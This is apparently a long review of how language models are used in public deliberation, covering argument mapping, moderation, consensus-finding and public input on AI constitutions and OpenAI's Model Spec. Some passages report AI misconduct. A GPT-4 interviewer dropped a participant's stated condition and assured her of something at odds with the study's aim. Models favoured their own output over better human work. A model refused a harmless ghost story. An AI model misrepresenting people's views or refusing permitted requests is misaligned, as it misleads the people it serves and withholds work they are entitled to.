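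Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) make the optimistic case in *Position* that language models can prompt people to reflect before they post, condense thousands of contributions, and moderate tens of thousands of people at once. Each extra participant then requires some computing and very little human time, and the price of running a model of a given quality has fallen about tenfold a year. If they are right, a map for 10,000 people, which would take about 2,760 hours to moderate at the Italian experiment's rate, could fit a town council's budget. They acknowledge that the evidence so far shows the parts of such a system working only in carefully designed settings.

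In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) used Anthropic's Claude to help run Polis conversations. In *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs*, Bhatia and Sukthankar (2024) tested language models as moderators on five Polis datasets. Models have improved so much since then that error rates from those years are weak evidence of what is possible now.

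### The Society Library's two kinds of map

The Society Library, a non-profit run by Jamie Joyce, has made argument maps by hand and with AI. One of its hand-made maps covers the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. Joyce says in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* that it contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from over 5,000 sources, including seismic safety hearings and activists' TikTok videos. The map took roughly 8,000 hours of research, or about 82 minutes per item, and the team stopped before finishing because the grant ran out.

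Joyce had long wanted to automate this work, and Foresight Institute's *Working Group 7* records her workshop presentation of a plan to build maps automatically from text, podcasts and videos. She recalls people calling the idea insane, and says the Society Library now builds maps ten times the size of the Diablo Canyon one. Building one of those by hand at the Diablo Canyon rate would take 80,000 hours, or about 48 people working for a year. The saving is probably enormous, but outsiders can't calculate it because Joyce doesn't give the hours or error rates for the automated maps.

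In her post, she responds to the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks projects that try to fix debate are doomed. She agrees with him that people who fight on social media won't move to a mapping site. The Society Library doesn't need them to, because it collects what people have already said elsewhere. It therefore doesn't have to teach the public a notation or give them a reason to write. But the baker's remark about customers on foot would appear on such a map only if she had made it somewhere the researchers or their programs looked, such as a council hearing.

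### BCause, from a meeting to a map

BCause starts with what people say in a room. The Open University group behind it includes Anna De Liddo, who also worked on the Utopia.de test. De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum (2026), in *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy*, describe how it turns a meeting into a map:

1. The organisers record the meeting with the participants' permission, and a speech-to-text service transcribes it.
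2. A language model trained on labelled examples finds the issues, positions (BCause's word for ideas) and arguments in the transcript.
3. A curator, the person in charge of the discussion, reviews this draft and edits it where necessary.
4. The curator checks that the new points fit into the existing online discussion, then merges them, and people can continue the debate there.

Another part of the program groups similar arguments. A language model gives each group a title and turns its main points into a policy recommendation, with links to the transcript passages it is based on. An official who doubts a recommendation can check what people said.

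In *BCause*, before the draft appears, the curator chooses whether to extract three to ten positions per issue and one to four arguments per position, and can tilt the selection towards supporting or opposing arguments (Anastasiou and De Liddo, 2025). These limits keep the map readable but also affect how the meeting looks. Suppose nine people at a Mill Street meeting give different reasons against closing the street and one person gives a reason for it. With a limit of four arguments, at least six of the ten reasons are left out of the map, and a curator who asks for more supporting arguments could make a lopsided meeting look evenly divided.

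Elguendouze, Anastasiou and colleagues (2025), in *AM4DSP*, measured the program's accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of the program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. A perfect score is 1. On 500 new statements from BCause, the best model scored 0.89 at telling positions from evidence and 0.90 at telling support from attack.

These are good results, but BCause's users had already written those statements as separate points. A transcript is harder, because the program has to find where each claim or reason starts and stops. DeBERTa, the type of model that De Liddo and colleagues name for use on transcripts, scored 0.49 on this task, and two models that generate text scored 0.77. The test scores the text piece by piece, so some of the errors are only mistakes about where a claim begins or ends. The test material was mostly televised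 US presidential debates, whose speakers prepare much more than speakers at a residents' meeting.

The two better models date from 2019 and 2022, and current ones would very likely beat them. Elguendouze and colleagues chose free models because they didn't want BCause to depend on paid services after its EU funding ended. The Diablo Canyon map shows why that independence matters, but using only free models may leave a publicly funded platform well behind the best available.

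BCause's benefit to a community is less clear. Earlier user studies assessed its layout, how well it helped people make sense of a discussion, and the quality of the discussion, but they did not include the automatic mapping. Elguendouze and colleagues say nobody has yet evaluated whether the extracted arguments help people deliberate. De Liddo and colleagues point out that people can now trace an idea from a conversation to a policy recommendation. This shows that the software does what its designers intended, but participants might be no better informed or more influential as a result.

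De Liddo and colleagues also held five workshops with 35 people from campaign groups, charities and other civic organisations to find out what they struggled with. The participants wanted to hear from under-represented people, build a shared understanding, see how results came about and affected policy, and fit new tools into existing ones, often in several languages. In one resulting scenario, a teenager called Alice uses an "impact tracker", a program that can check whether the European Parliament took up any of her group's points but can't make members consider them.

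BCause also has a simpler pilot in a district of Milan, where residents report local problems through the messaging app Telegram. A language model assigns each report to a municipal service and asks the resident to confirm the category. Administrators can check every report before publication or only screen for abuse. Anastasiou and De Liddo call the pilot effective but give no figures. They worry that checking the AI's work could overload moderators, a problem they leave for future research.

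### Programs that moderate and ask questions

Klein has also tried giving some of a moderator's work to a language model. In *Moderating Large Scale Online Deliberative Processes with Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Babatunde, Nnanna and Klein, 2025), ChatGPT-4o successfully separated the ideas in a post and sorted them into solutions, barriers and metrics (ways to measure success). It was weakest at deciding whether an argument was for or against something, which can depend on how the argument affects other claims. For example, "Most of the bakery's customers come on foot" supports closing Mill Street only because it weakens the claim about lost trade. ChatGPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models should do better.

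*Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and Bhatia, 2026) proposes a system with three language-model agents. A participant writes ordinary prose, which the first agent, the Reflector, turns into a small personal map. The Socratic Guide asks about gaps and assumptions, and the participant can revise the text as often as she likes before submitting it. The Curator then adds her points to the group's map and merges near-duplicates, keeping links to each original post.

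The worked example shows how easily a map can misstate what somebody meant. A student writes that collaborative documents "can be very confusing", especially large spreadsheets. The Reflector records the claim "Collaborative editing is confusing" and gives information overload as the reason. The student made a weaker claim and never mentioned information overload. The agent has therefore supplied some of the argumentative content, although Bhatia and colleagues say that participants write all of it themselves. The student can at least see the personal map and revise her text before submitting it, which speakers at a recorded meeting cannot do.

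Guided Sensemaking is a design whose effects have not yet been measured. Its inventors cite an experiment by Nomura and colleagues in which people who brainstormed with IBIS-based agents produced more ideas each and felt less hesitant than people in human-only groups. Enríquez and colleagues describe a study in which another chatbot asked Socratic questions and made extreme positions more moderate. People's arguments got no better, so the chatbot apparently had this effect by helping them consider other perspectives. A questioning agent might therefore help calm a dispute even if it doesn't improve the map.

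The adhocracy+ platform, which local governments use for consultations, provides some evidence about motivation. Enríquez and colleagues report that Behrendt and colleagues (2025) tested AI modules there, and that participation increased with a module that recommended comments to users. Users also thought the discussion was better and felt just as free to make up their own minds. Like the bot that raised missing arguments in ten-minute chats, this module helped an ordinary discussion without anyone having to build a map.

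People in a discussion lose some of the benefits of mapping when it is fully automated. *MeetMap* (2025) compared online meetings in which participants built a map with AI help, the AI built the map, or participants used shared notes. Participants thought both kinds of map reflected their decisions more accurately than the notes did. Those who built the map felt more motivated and more in control, and in three of ten groups they created nodes to steer the conversation. The harvesters on Utopia.de had also said that making a map helped them understand the topic, and nobody gets that practice when a program makes the map for them.

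### Stanford's video rooms

Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform puts 8 to 15 people in a video call to discuss proposals that the organisers have prepared. It does not produce an argument map. Compendium needed a trained facilitator for every group, but this platform has no human moderator and uses rules to do most of a moderator's work.

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* describes these in detail. A participant clicks a button to join a visible queue and gets 45 seconds to speak. Others can interrupt for 15 seconds, during which the speaker's clock stops. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the program encourages everyone to speak, and it privately encourages anyone who has been silent for about three minutes. Participants can vote to move on to the next topic, and if they overrun by 20 per cent, the program moves them on without a vote.

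AI has a smaller role. It transcribes speech, tracks which arguments the group has discussed, and includes neglected ones in some of the private messages. When it flags possible abuse, the program asks other participants for their opinion and passes the case to a human supervisor. Gelauff and the platform's other developers want a person to approve most AI interventions in a live discussion, because a bad one may be impossible to undo.

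The largest event on the platform, in December 2022, brought together 7,863 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual worlds. The rooms ran for a total of 1,736 hours, with about 11 people present on average. Human moderators would have had to cover all those hours in 19 languages. People still had to write and check the agenda, recruit participants, supervise the rooms and answer requests for help.

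A randomised trial in Finland compared the platform with discussions led by human moderators, both in person and on ordinary video calls. Participants' opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats. An audio-only trial in Nepal produced mostly similar results. Human moderators may still have helped in ways that opinion surveys don't measure, but these trials are stronger tests than any of the automatic mapping systems has had.

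The private messages seem to work too. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) found that they increased requests to speak by 65 per cent, and that the resulting contributions were similar in quality to others. A language model from that period rated the quality, and Gelauff and colleagues call its ratings somewhat noisy, so a small drop could have gone unnoticed.

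The platform takes far more time than Polis. At the 2022 event, participants spent an average of 2.4 hours in the rooms, compared with a few minutes on a typical first visit to Polis. They also had to turn up at a set time. The discussions mainly produce transcripts, survey answers and, if the organisers want them, two questions per room for a panel of experts. Someone who missed the event can't look up the best reply to an argument, as they could in a map.

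### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine writes a statement that a small group can agree on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each participant writes an opinion, and a language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model, the reward model, predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the program uses these predicted rankings to choose a winner in a simulated election. Participants criticise the winning statement, and the program repeats the process with their criticisms to produce a revised version.

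Suppose five Mill Street residents take part and the program writes three drafts: close the street all day (A), close it around school hours (B), or only put up warning signs (C). It predicts these rankings:

| Participants | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parents | A | B | C |
| Two shopkeepers | C | B | A |
| One other resident | B | A | C |

If only first choices counted, A and C would tie with two votes each. But when the program compares the drafts in pairs, B beats A by three votes to two, because the shopkeepers and the other resident prefer it. B also beats C by the same margin, because the parents and the other resident prefer it. So B wins even though only one person ranked it first.

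Across the experiments, 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also tended to converge. The team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of people in the UK. A 56 per cent preference is a modest lead, but even matching a human mediator would be valuable if the program cost much less.

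*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) objects that the machine was tested on groups of about five, although people want to use language models for deliberation mainly because they promise scale. Participants have to supply opinions first, and personalising a reward model for each person becomes too demanding as numbers grow. Another method, Generative Social Choice, covered 100 people but split them into groups of at most 20, because the model could process only a limited amount of text at once. Newer models can process far more, but 10,000 people in groups of five would still produce 2,000 statements that someone or something would have to combine.

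Enríquez and colleagues prefer programs that find agreement among statements people have written to programs that write the statement themselves, because the second kind may replace the participants' own work of reaching agreement. This is a reason to be careful with the Habermas Machine, though its participants do criticise and judge the text. A group statement also records less than a map. It can show the council that the five residents accept B, but it may not show that the shopkeepers agreed only because deliveries could continue.

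### What changes for the four obstacles

These systems help much more with some of the old problems than with others.

| System | Upkeep | Effort for participants | Reason to take part | Tie to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society Library | AI collects and structures much of the material | none, since the public doesn't write | not needed from writers | depends on the client |
| BCause | a curator checks a draft | people can just talk | little change | produces recommendations, but nobody has to act on them |
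| Guided Sensemaking | agents place and merge points (untested) | no notation, but more questions to consider | authors can trace their contributions | none |
| adhocracy+ recommendations | no known saving | no notation | participation rose | none added |
| Stanford's platform | no moderator in each room | no notation, but hours of attendance | organisers recruit participants | depends on the organiser |
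| Habermas Machine | no human mediator | a written opinion and a criticism | a group statement soon after | none |

The notation is the easiest obstacle to remove. D-BAS had already let users avoid it by asking them a series of questions, and language models can now let people write a normal paragraph instead. Choosing the question at the top of a map is still a problem, because the choice favours some answers over others even when a model makes it.

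Language models also reduce the work of maintaining an argument map, particularly the search for duplicates. A model can recognise that two points are related even if they share few words, though it may still merge them when one is a reason for the other.

Language models could ease part of the motive problem in a way earlier platforms couldn't. If ten shopkeepers write about losing trade, the program can keep all ten posts and link them to a single node. Each shopkeeper can speak in her own words and get replies, while readers see the point once. Guided Sensemaking's Curator would work roughly like this. Whether the shopkeepers would bother to post depends on who reads and answers them, and nobody has tested that.

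None of the systems gives participants a mandate. Meta commissioned the 2022 event on Stanford's platform, so at least one organisation had a reason to look at the results, but commissioning a discussion isn't a promise to act on it. Such a promise could even become harder to keep if easier participation brings in more ideas. A council that agrees to answer every idea might manage 78 answers but not 5,000. It could have a language model write the replies, but Osale.ee showed that replies have little value when they are only a formality.

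### Checking the program's work

When a program drafts the map, people spend their time checking instead of writing. Suppose a person needs seven minutes to write and place a node by hand, one minute to check a drafted node, and six more minutes to fix it if it is wrong. If one draft in ten is wrong, the average node takes 1.6 minutes instead of seven. But the total time still increases if easier participation brings in more than about 4.4 times as many nodes.

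A curator can check each BCause node against the linked passage in the transcript, but finding reasons the program missed takes longer because no node points to them. She has to read the whole transcript, about 9,000 words for an hour of continuous talk at 150 words a minute. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that language-model summaries tend to under-represent minority views and can change with the order of the input, which are errors a curator would miss if she checked only the draft.

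Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the language model Grok, shows what can happen when text is easier to produce than to correct. Readers can suggest changes, but the queue stalled with more than 13,000 waiting. One person working full-time would need about 11 weeks to go through them at two minutes each. The queue may have stalled because the owner had other priorities, so this doesn't prove that checking at such a scale is impossible. On Wikipedia, readers can usually make corrections themselves.

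Contributors can do some of the checking themselves because they know what they meant. In Milan, the resident who sends a report confirms its category, which takes a few seconds and needs no moderator. The baker could similarly check the nodes made from her post and correct any that misrepresent her. She can't judge whether the program has wrongly merged her point with someone else's, so a moderator would still have to handle those cases, but would have fewer cases overall.

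Having another language model do the rest of the checking could introduce bias. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks came from Epoch's own work, such as analysing a data centre, so the preference may be weaker for something as short as a node. But if it carries over, a model that compares its own wording of the baker's point with her correction might keep its own version just because it wrote it. Using a different model and hiding who wrote each version could reduce this bias. Community Notes leaves the decision to human raters even when AI writes the notes, which is safer but takes up volunteers' time.

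### Finding readers

A program can write a map with 50,000 nodes, but few people will want to read one. The Diablo Canyon map was already too large to fit on one screen. The Society Library turns its maps into reports, draft legislation, chatbots and models that help people decide, and uses the maps to show where the conclusions came from. Joyce says it was never trying to sell the maps themselves. Her examples of users include a mediator who helps cities with ballot decisions, a senator, a think tank and OpenAI's policy team. Debategraph likewise did best with clients who wanted a well-organised briefing.

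Language models make it easier to serve these readers, because each can get a version that suits them. A councillor could ask for one page on Mill Street, and the baker could ask only about trade. But language models also give these readers less reason to visit an argument-mapping site, because anyone can ask a general chatbot for the arguments about closing a street to cars and get a good list in seconds, even if nobody has mapped them.

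A map of Mill Street would still contain information the chatbot lacks, such as how the baker's customers travel and when the pharmacy gets its deliveries. It would also let a reader check who made a claim and what others said in reply. Officials, journalists and opponents of a decision might care a great deal about that, but most other people probably won't. Joyce herself expects few people to study maps unless someone, such as a teacher, requires it. She also accepts that language models may one day do this kind of inquiry reliably and openly on their own, and says the Society Library's mission would then be accomplished.

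## What the record implies for public input on AI values

Some companies that train language models have asked the public how those models should behave. They can recruit participants through survey firms instead of waiting for volunteers. They can also train a model on the result, so it doesn't need readers to have an effect, though each company decides whether to do that.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

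Anthropic trains its model Claude partly with a method called Constitutional AI. Its staff write a "constitution", a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." A language model judges which possible answers best fit these principles, and training makes Claude more likely to give answers like those.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, let members of the public supply the principles instead. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe six steps:

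1. Recruitment: A survey firm supplied 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region.
2. Voting: The team entered 21 statements of its own in Polis, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.
3. Moderation: The team removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. That left 275.
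4. Selection: The team ranked these by Polis's group-informed consensus score and worked down the list until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score to qualify was 0.723.
5. Merging: Three people separately combined similar statements, then settled their differences by consensus.
6. Rewording: "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished constitution had 75 principles.

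The sample was probably more interested in AI than the public it was meant to represent. To qualify, people had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read about it in the past four months, because pilots without this filter had attracted poor submissions. Huang and colleagues thought the filter would do little harm, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, but qualifying required more than that.

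Moderators removed about three quarters of the statements, compared with 45 per cent in the Polis conversations that Gelauff studied. Some of their decisions depended on what models could do at the time. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. Models can now send messages and use websites, so the same statement would be relevant today.

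Merging statements lost some of what people had written. One participant wanted the AI to "show concern for all" and to stick to facts without injecting its opinion. The team combined this with a similar statement to produce "The AI should stick with facts over opinion", which left out the concern for all. The team did not go back to the participants about its changes, whereas authors in the Italian mapping experiment received a notice of every change and could reject it.

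*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. The score multiplies support across groups, and Polis found two here. To reach the threshold of roughly 0.72, a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 per cent in each (0.85 × 0.85). Even if everyone in one group supported it, it needed 72 per cent of the other, so a bare majority couldn't impose anything. But a small minority spread across both groups, such as disabled people, still depended on everyone else's goodwill. Here they had it, and the constitution includes a principle about accessibility.

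Requiring such broad support also excludes questions on which people disagree. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support across the groups, so the constitution has no principle on the matter. An argument map would have kept both statements, with the reasons for each.

### How the trained model differed

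The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half their concepts. The public version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and described good behaviour to encourage more often than bad behaviour to avoid.

Both models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The raters also compared the models for harm and found a small gap, equivalent to one model winning about 53 of 100 comparisons. It is unclear which model did better, because the paper calls this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

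The public model's answers to political questions were two or three percentage points less similar to those of every American political group than the other model's were. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for impartiality, which makes a model's answers less like their own.

When a vote records only a rule, a model may apply it in ways the voters didn't intend. Asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, apparently because one of its principles was "Choose the response that is least scary," while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote the story. People who approved of that principle may have been thinking of threats or sinister robots, and many would probably have been happy to let an adult have a ghost story, but their votes didn't record that.

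These examples suggest that the constitution affected the model, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well the model followed the principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how far such a model follows any specific principle. Some principles also conflict. One favours going along with the conversation "without filter", while others discourage dangerous or hateful answers. The team left the model to choose between them.

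### Values cards and the moral graph

The Meaning Alignment Institute tried to collect something more specific than general principles. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that the public constitution is too vague to guide a model. One principle, for example, is to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Some of their other examples are less fair. They cite "The AI should not give advice" as a value participants agreed on, but Huang and colleagues list a nearly identical statement among those that failed for lack of support.

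Their alternative, the moral graph, had support from OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme. They recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and matched them to the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to ChatGPT, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the 6 January rioters had used.

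A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If people replied with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made in their lives and what they had paid attention to. It turned their answers into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to look for. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for instance, lists signs of genuine curiosity and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. Of the participants, 97 per cent ended up with a card, and 85 cards remained after the program merged duplicates.

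One published interview shows both the strength and the danger of this approach. The participant began by calling abortion murder. When asked about her own life, she described how scared she had been when she once thought she was pregnant, which a vote would not have revealed. The chatbot then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected several times that she couldn't encourage anyone to follow another religion, and finally accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her and finished without adding this condition. It had also assured her that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, although the aim was to find values for a shared model.

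In the second stage, participants compared the cards. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which somebody moves from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. A person became wiser if the new value made the old one unnecessary in that situation, either by getting closer to what mattered or by balancing the old value with something else important. If most people agreed, the program drew an arrow from the old card to the new one. The finished graph had 100 arrows.

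### How three cards produce a winner

The parenting request produced cards about instilling discipline, sparking curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Participants agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity was a gain in wisdom. Discipline and curiosity can both give a child a sense of achievement, and participants thought curiosity did so more effectively. They saw no such relationship between curiosity and a healthy family environment, which matter for different reasons.

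To find the winning cards, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, which Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. A card scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring cards. In the usual version, the three cards start with equal shares of one point and repeat the following steps until the scores settle:

- Each card passes 85 per cent of its score along its arrow.
- A card with no outgoing arrow divides that 85 per cent equally among all three cards.
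- Every card divides its remaining 15 per cent equally among all three.

The table shows the result for the actual judgements, and for an imaginary case in which participants had also judged family wiser than curiosity.

| Card | Actual: discipline → curiosity | Imaginary: discipline → curiosity → family |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Curiosity | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Family | 0.26 | 0.47 |

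Curiosity wins in the actual case. In the imaginary one, curiosity beat discipline and family beat curiosity, so a simple count of wins would leave curiosity and family tied. Family wins because the support curiosity received from discipline carries over to family, even though nobody compared family with discipline directly. This assumes that people who accept both steps would also accept the jump from discipline to family. Klingefjord and colleagues found some evidence for this over one step, but want more research.

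The moral graph is the closest of these methods to an argument map. It holds separate short points, merges duplicates and joins them with links that have a defined meaning. Anyone can trace a card back to what people said, and participants respond to one another's values, at least indirectly. But while participants supplied what IBIS calls ideas, GPT-4 supplied most of the arguments by writing a story to justify each move from one value to another. The graph also has only one kind of link, so a participant who rejects a story can't record why.

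### What the graph leaves open

About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their card had ended up in a fair position. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis discussions with separate samples of 300 people, and the moral graph scored higher on every question they compared. But they had designed the graph, and people may just prefer being interviewed to voting on a list.

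The graph was also meant to bring out expertise without anyone choosing the experts. In 60 conversations about the abortion request, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is encouraging, but it concerns one value, which came up in only about 13 of those conversations. Some participants would also dispute that this experience makes someone an expert on the question, and might trust a priest or a doctor more.

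The stories are a more serious weakness. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so agreement may partly reflect good storytelling. Showing other participants an equally good story in the opposite direction would help test this. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk and concede that the graph can't settle conflicts in which one side has to lose. They left out the few value conflicts they couldn't reconcile and ignored the arrows in one small loop of circular judgements. They had not trained a model on the graph when they published, so its effect on a model's behaviour was unknown.

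### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's exercise concerned its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and people were already using those models. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. They all had to be able to read English, but they could write their explanations in their own language.

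OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked the answers, explained their choices and rated criteria for a good answer. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its ranking about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed with it most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

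The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges this, and adds that a different model might have interpreted the Spec differently.

OpenAI's team tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a language model looked for patterns and tested possible new wording. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed that people would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. But OpenAI concluded that reading by hand wouldn't scale to larger surveys, a problem forum organisers had also faced at Intel and Google.

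An internal review then decided what to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), two summaries of the announcement, give the same outcomes:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party | adopted | clarified the existing rule |
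| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | declined | risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | deferred | needed more research and product work |

OpenAI adopted the change closest to its existing policy. A large share of participants had supported the deferred proposal, but the survey left OpenAI free to take it up or drop it as its plans changed. In October 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that OpenAI would allow erotica for adults and that its chief executive had defended the decision against critics. Five months later, *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (Axios, 2026) described the company retreating from adult content to concentrate on business tools and revenue.

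### Keeping the criteria

In *CoVal*, OpenAI researchers Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later released around 15,000 of the criteria that participants had rated and written, covering 986 requests. For each request, participants had rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own.

One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some people wanted the answer to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted it to include relevant Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both criteria. A shorter version, limited to at most four compatible criteria per request, includes neither, so people who read only that version won't see the disagreement.

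Participants couldn't respond to one another here either. Each new criterion was shown only to the person who wrote it, so nobody else rated it. To score a model's answer, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If their average ratings are equal, a criterion with 16 raters therefore counts only twice as much as a criterion with one. This protects unusual views, but it also gives a lot of weight to one person's enthusiasm.

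Hitzig and colleagues tested these scores with 982 people, who ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The criteria reflect some of what people want, but much less than their full reasons. OpenAI presents them as a research tool and has not adopted them as rules.

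### Repeated rounds

OpenAI had consulted the public before. According to a transcript PDIS published, 1,000 Americans used All Our Ideas to prioritise competing values such as honesty and avoiding harm. Their answers set the agenda for an online forum, so in that case participants chose some of the questions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

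The Collective Intelligence Project runs its own survey, the Global Dialogues, in repeated rounds and publishes the data. It says in *Global Dialogues Challenge* that it is collecting responses from thousands of people in more than 70 countries. In a reply to a reader, it said one round had 1,000 people from around 70 countries, or about 14 per country on average. That may be enough to describe opinion worldwide, but not to say what Kenyans or Brazilians think. Researchers can still use the repeated rounds to see whether people's trust in AI is changing.

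The project also held a contest to encourage people to use its data. According to OpenAI, more than 400 people registered, winners shared a $10,000 fund, and the judges included people from OpenAI and Mozilla. This is a better start than most argument maps had, since their builders usually just hoped that readers would turn up. But taking part in the judging didn't commit OpenAI to changing its models. *Democracy and AI*, by the organisers at the Collective Intelligence Project, describes oversight of AI as existing in principle, with limited "usable leverage".

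The table puts the four exercises through the questions that decided the fate of earlier platforms.

| | Public constitution | Moral graph | OpenAI's survey and criteria | Global Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the structuring? | researchers | mostly GPT-4 | researchers and language models | the organisers |
| Who moderated? | researchers | a program merged duplicates | language models, with human review | the organisers |
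| Why did people take part? | a survey firm recruited them | a paid research service recruited them | OpenAI recruited them | the organisers recruited a sample |
| Did reasons survive? | hardly at all | partly, in the cards | partly, as explanations and criteria | depends on how others use the data |
| What was the mandate? | a promise to use the rules in a chatbot | none | internal review decided | none |
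| Did it happen again? | one full round | a larger graph was planned | pilots, then a survey and a follow-up | yes |

### The case for paid samples

Defenders can fairly say that recruitment, the problem that made Arbital fail, is now almost trivial. The median participant in the moral graph study took 15 minutes. At $15.50 an hour, the minimum that Huang and colleagues paid the people who rated their models, 500 interviews of that length would cost about $1,900 in wages. Fees, computing and researchers' salaries would add a good deal to that.

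Recruited participants also come back. Of the roughly 1,000 people in OpenAI's survey, 685 returned for the later test, whereas few Polis participants in Gelauff's study returned for a second session. A paid sample can also include people who would never join a debate unprompted, such as Mill Street residents who rarely visit the shops.

Payment works best for a short task with a clear end. People need to correct and extend a public argument map for years, and paying them to do so would cost far more. Organisers also decide whom to leave out, for example by requiring English or asking who has read about AI. People who take part for the money may not think very hard. Huang and colleagues suggest letting participants deliberate and showing them how principles change a model's answers, but both would make the task longer and more expensive.

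### Who makes the decision

Critics reply that a company still makes the decision if it chooses the questions, the sample and how the results are used. In OpenAI's survey, participants could rank only the answers they were shown. For the public constitution, the organisers wrote the opening statements and matched the number of ideas to Anthropic's own constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and that staff from across the company approve the final version. Public feedback is one of several sources they draw on, and OpenAI says this feedback is less likely to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy.

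Participants in these exercises also give their views only on how a model should behave, not on whether the company should build the next one, when to release it or who should profit. This is like Mill Street's council asking residents how wide the new pavement should be without asking whether to close the street. Huang and colleagues accept part of this criticism and warn that their work could distract from the need for public input into how companies are run.

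The public constitution came closest to having a mandate. The team told participants it would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", and it did train a model on them. That is a more direct effect than any argument-mapping platform can show. But the model was an experiment, and Huang and colleagues don't report any commitment to put the public's principles into Anthropic's products.

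The critics are right about who holds the power, but that doesn't mean a company should do whatever its survey recommends. OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and helping somebody write to a particular group of voters can look harmless until one campaign sends a million such messages. OpenAI says its study wasn't designed to capture such effects.

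OpenAI could have put that objection to the participants and asked whether they still disagreed. It didn't check the final proposals with them, although hundreds of the same people later came back for another study. OpenAI gave reasons for its refusal, which is better than the formal replies on Osale.ee, but participants had no chance to respond to those reasons before the company decided.

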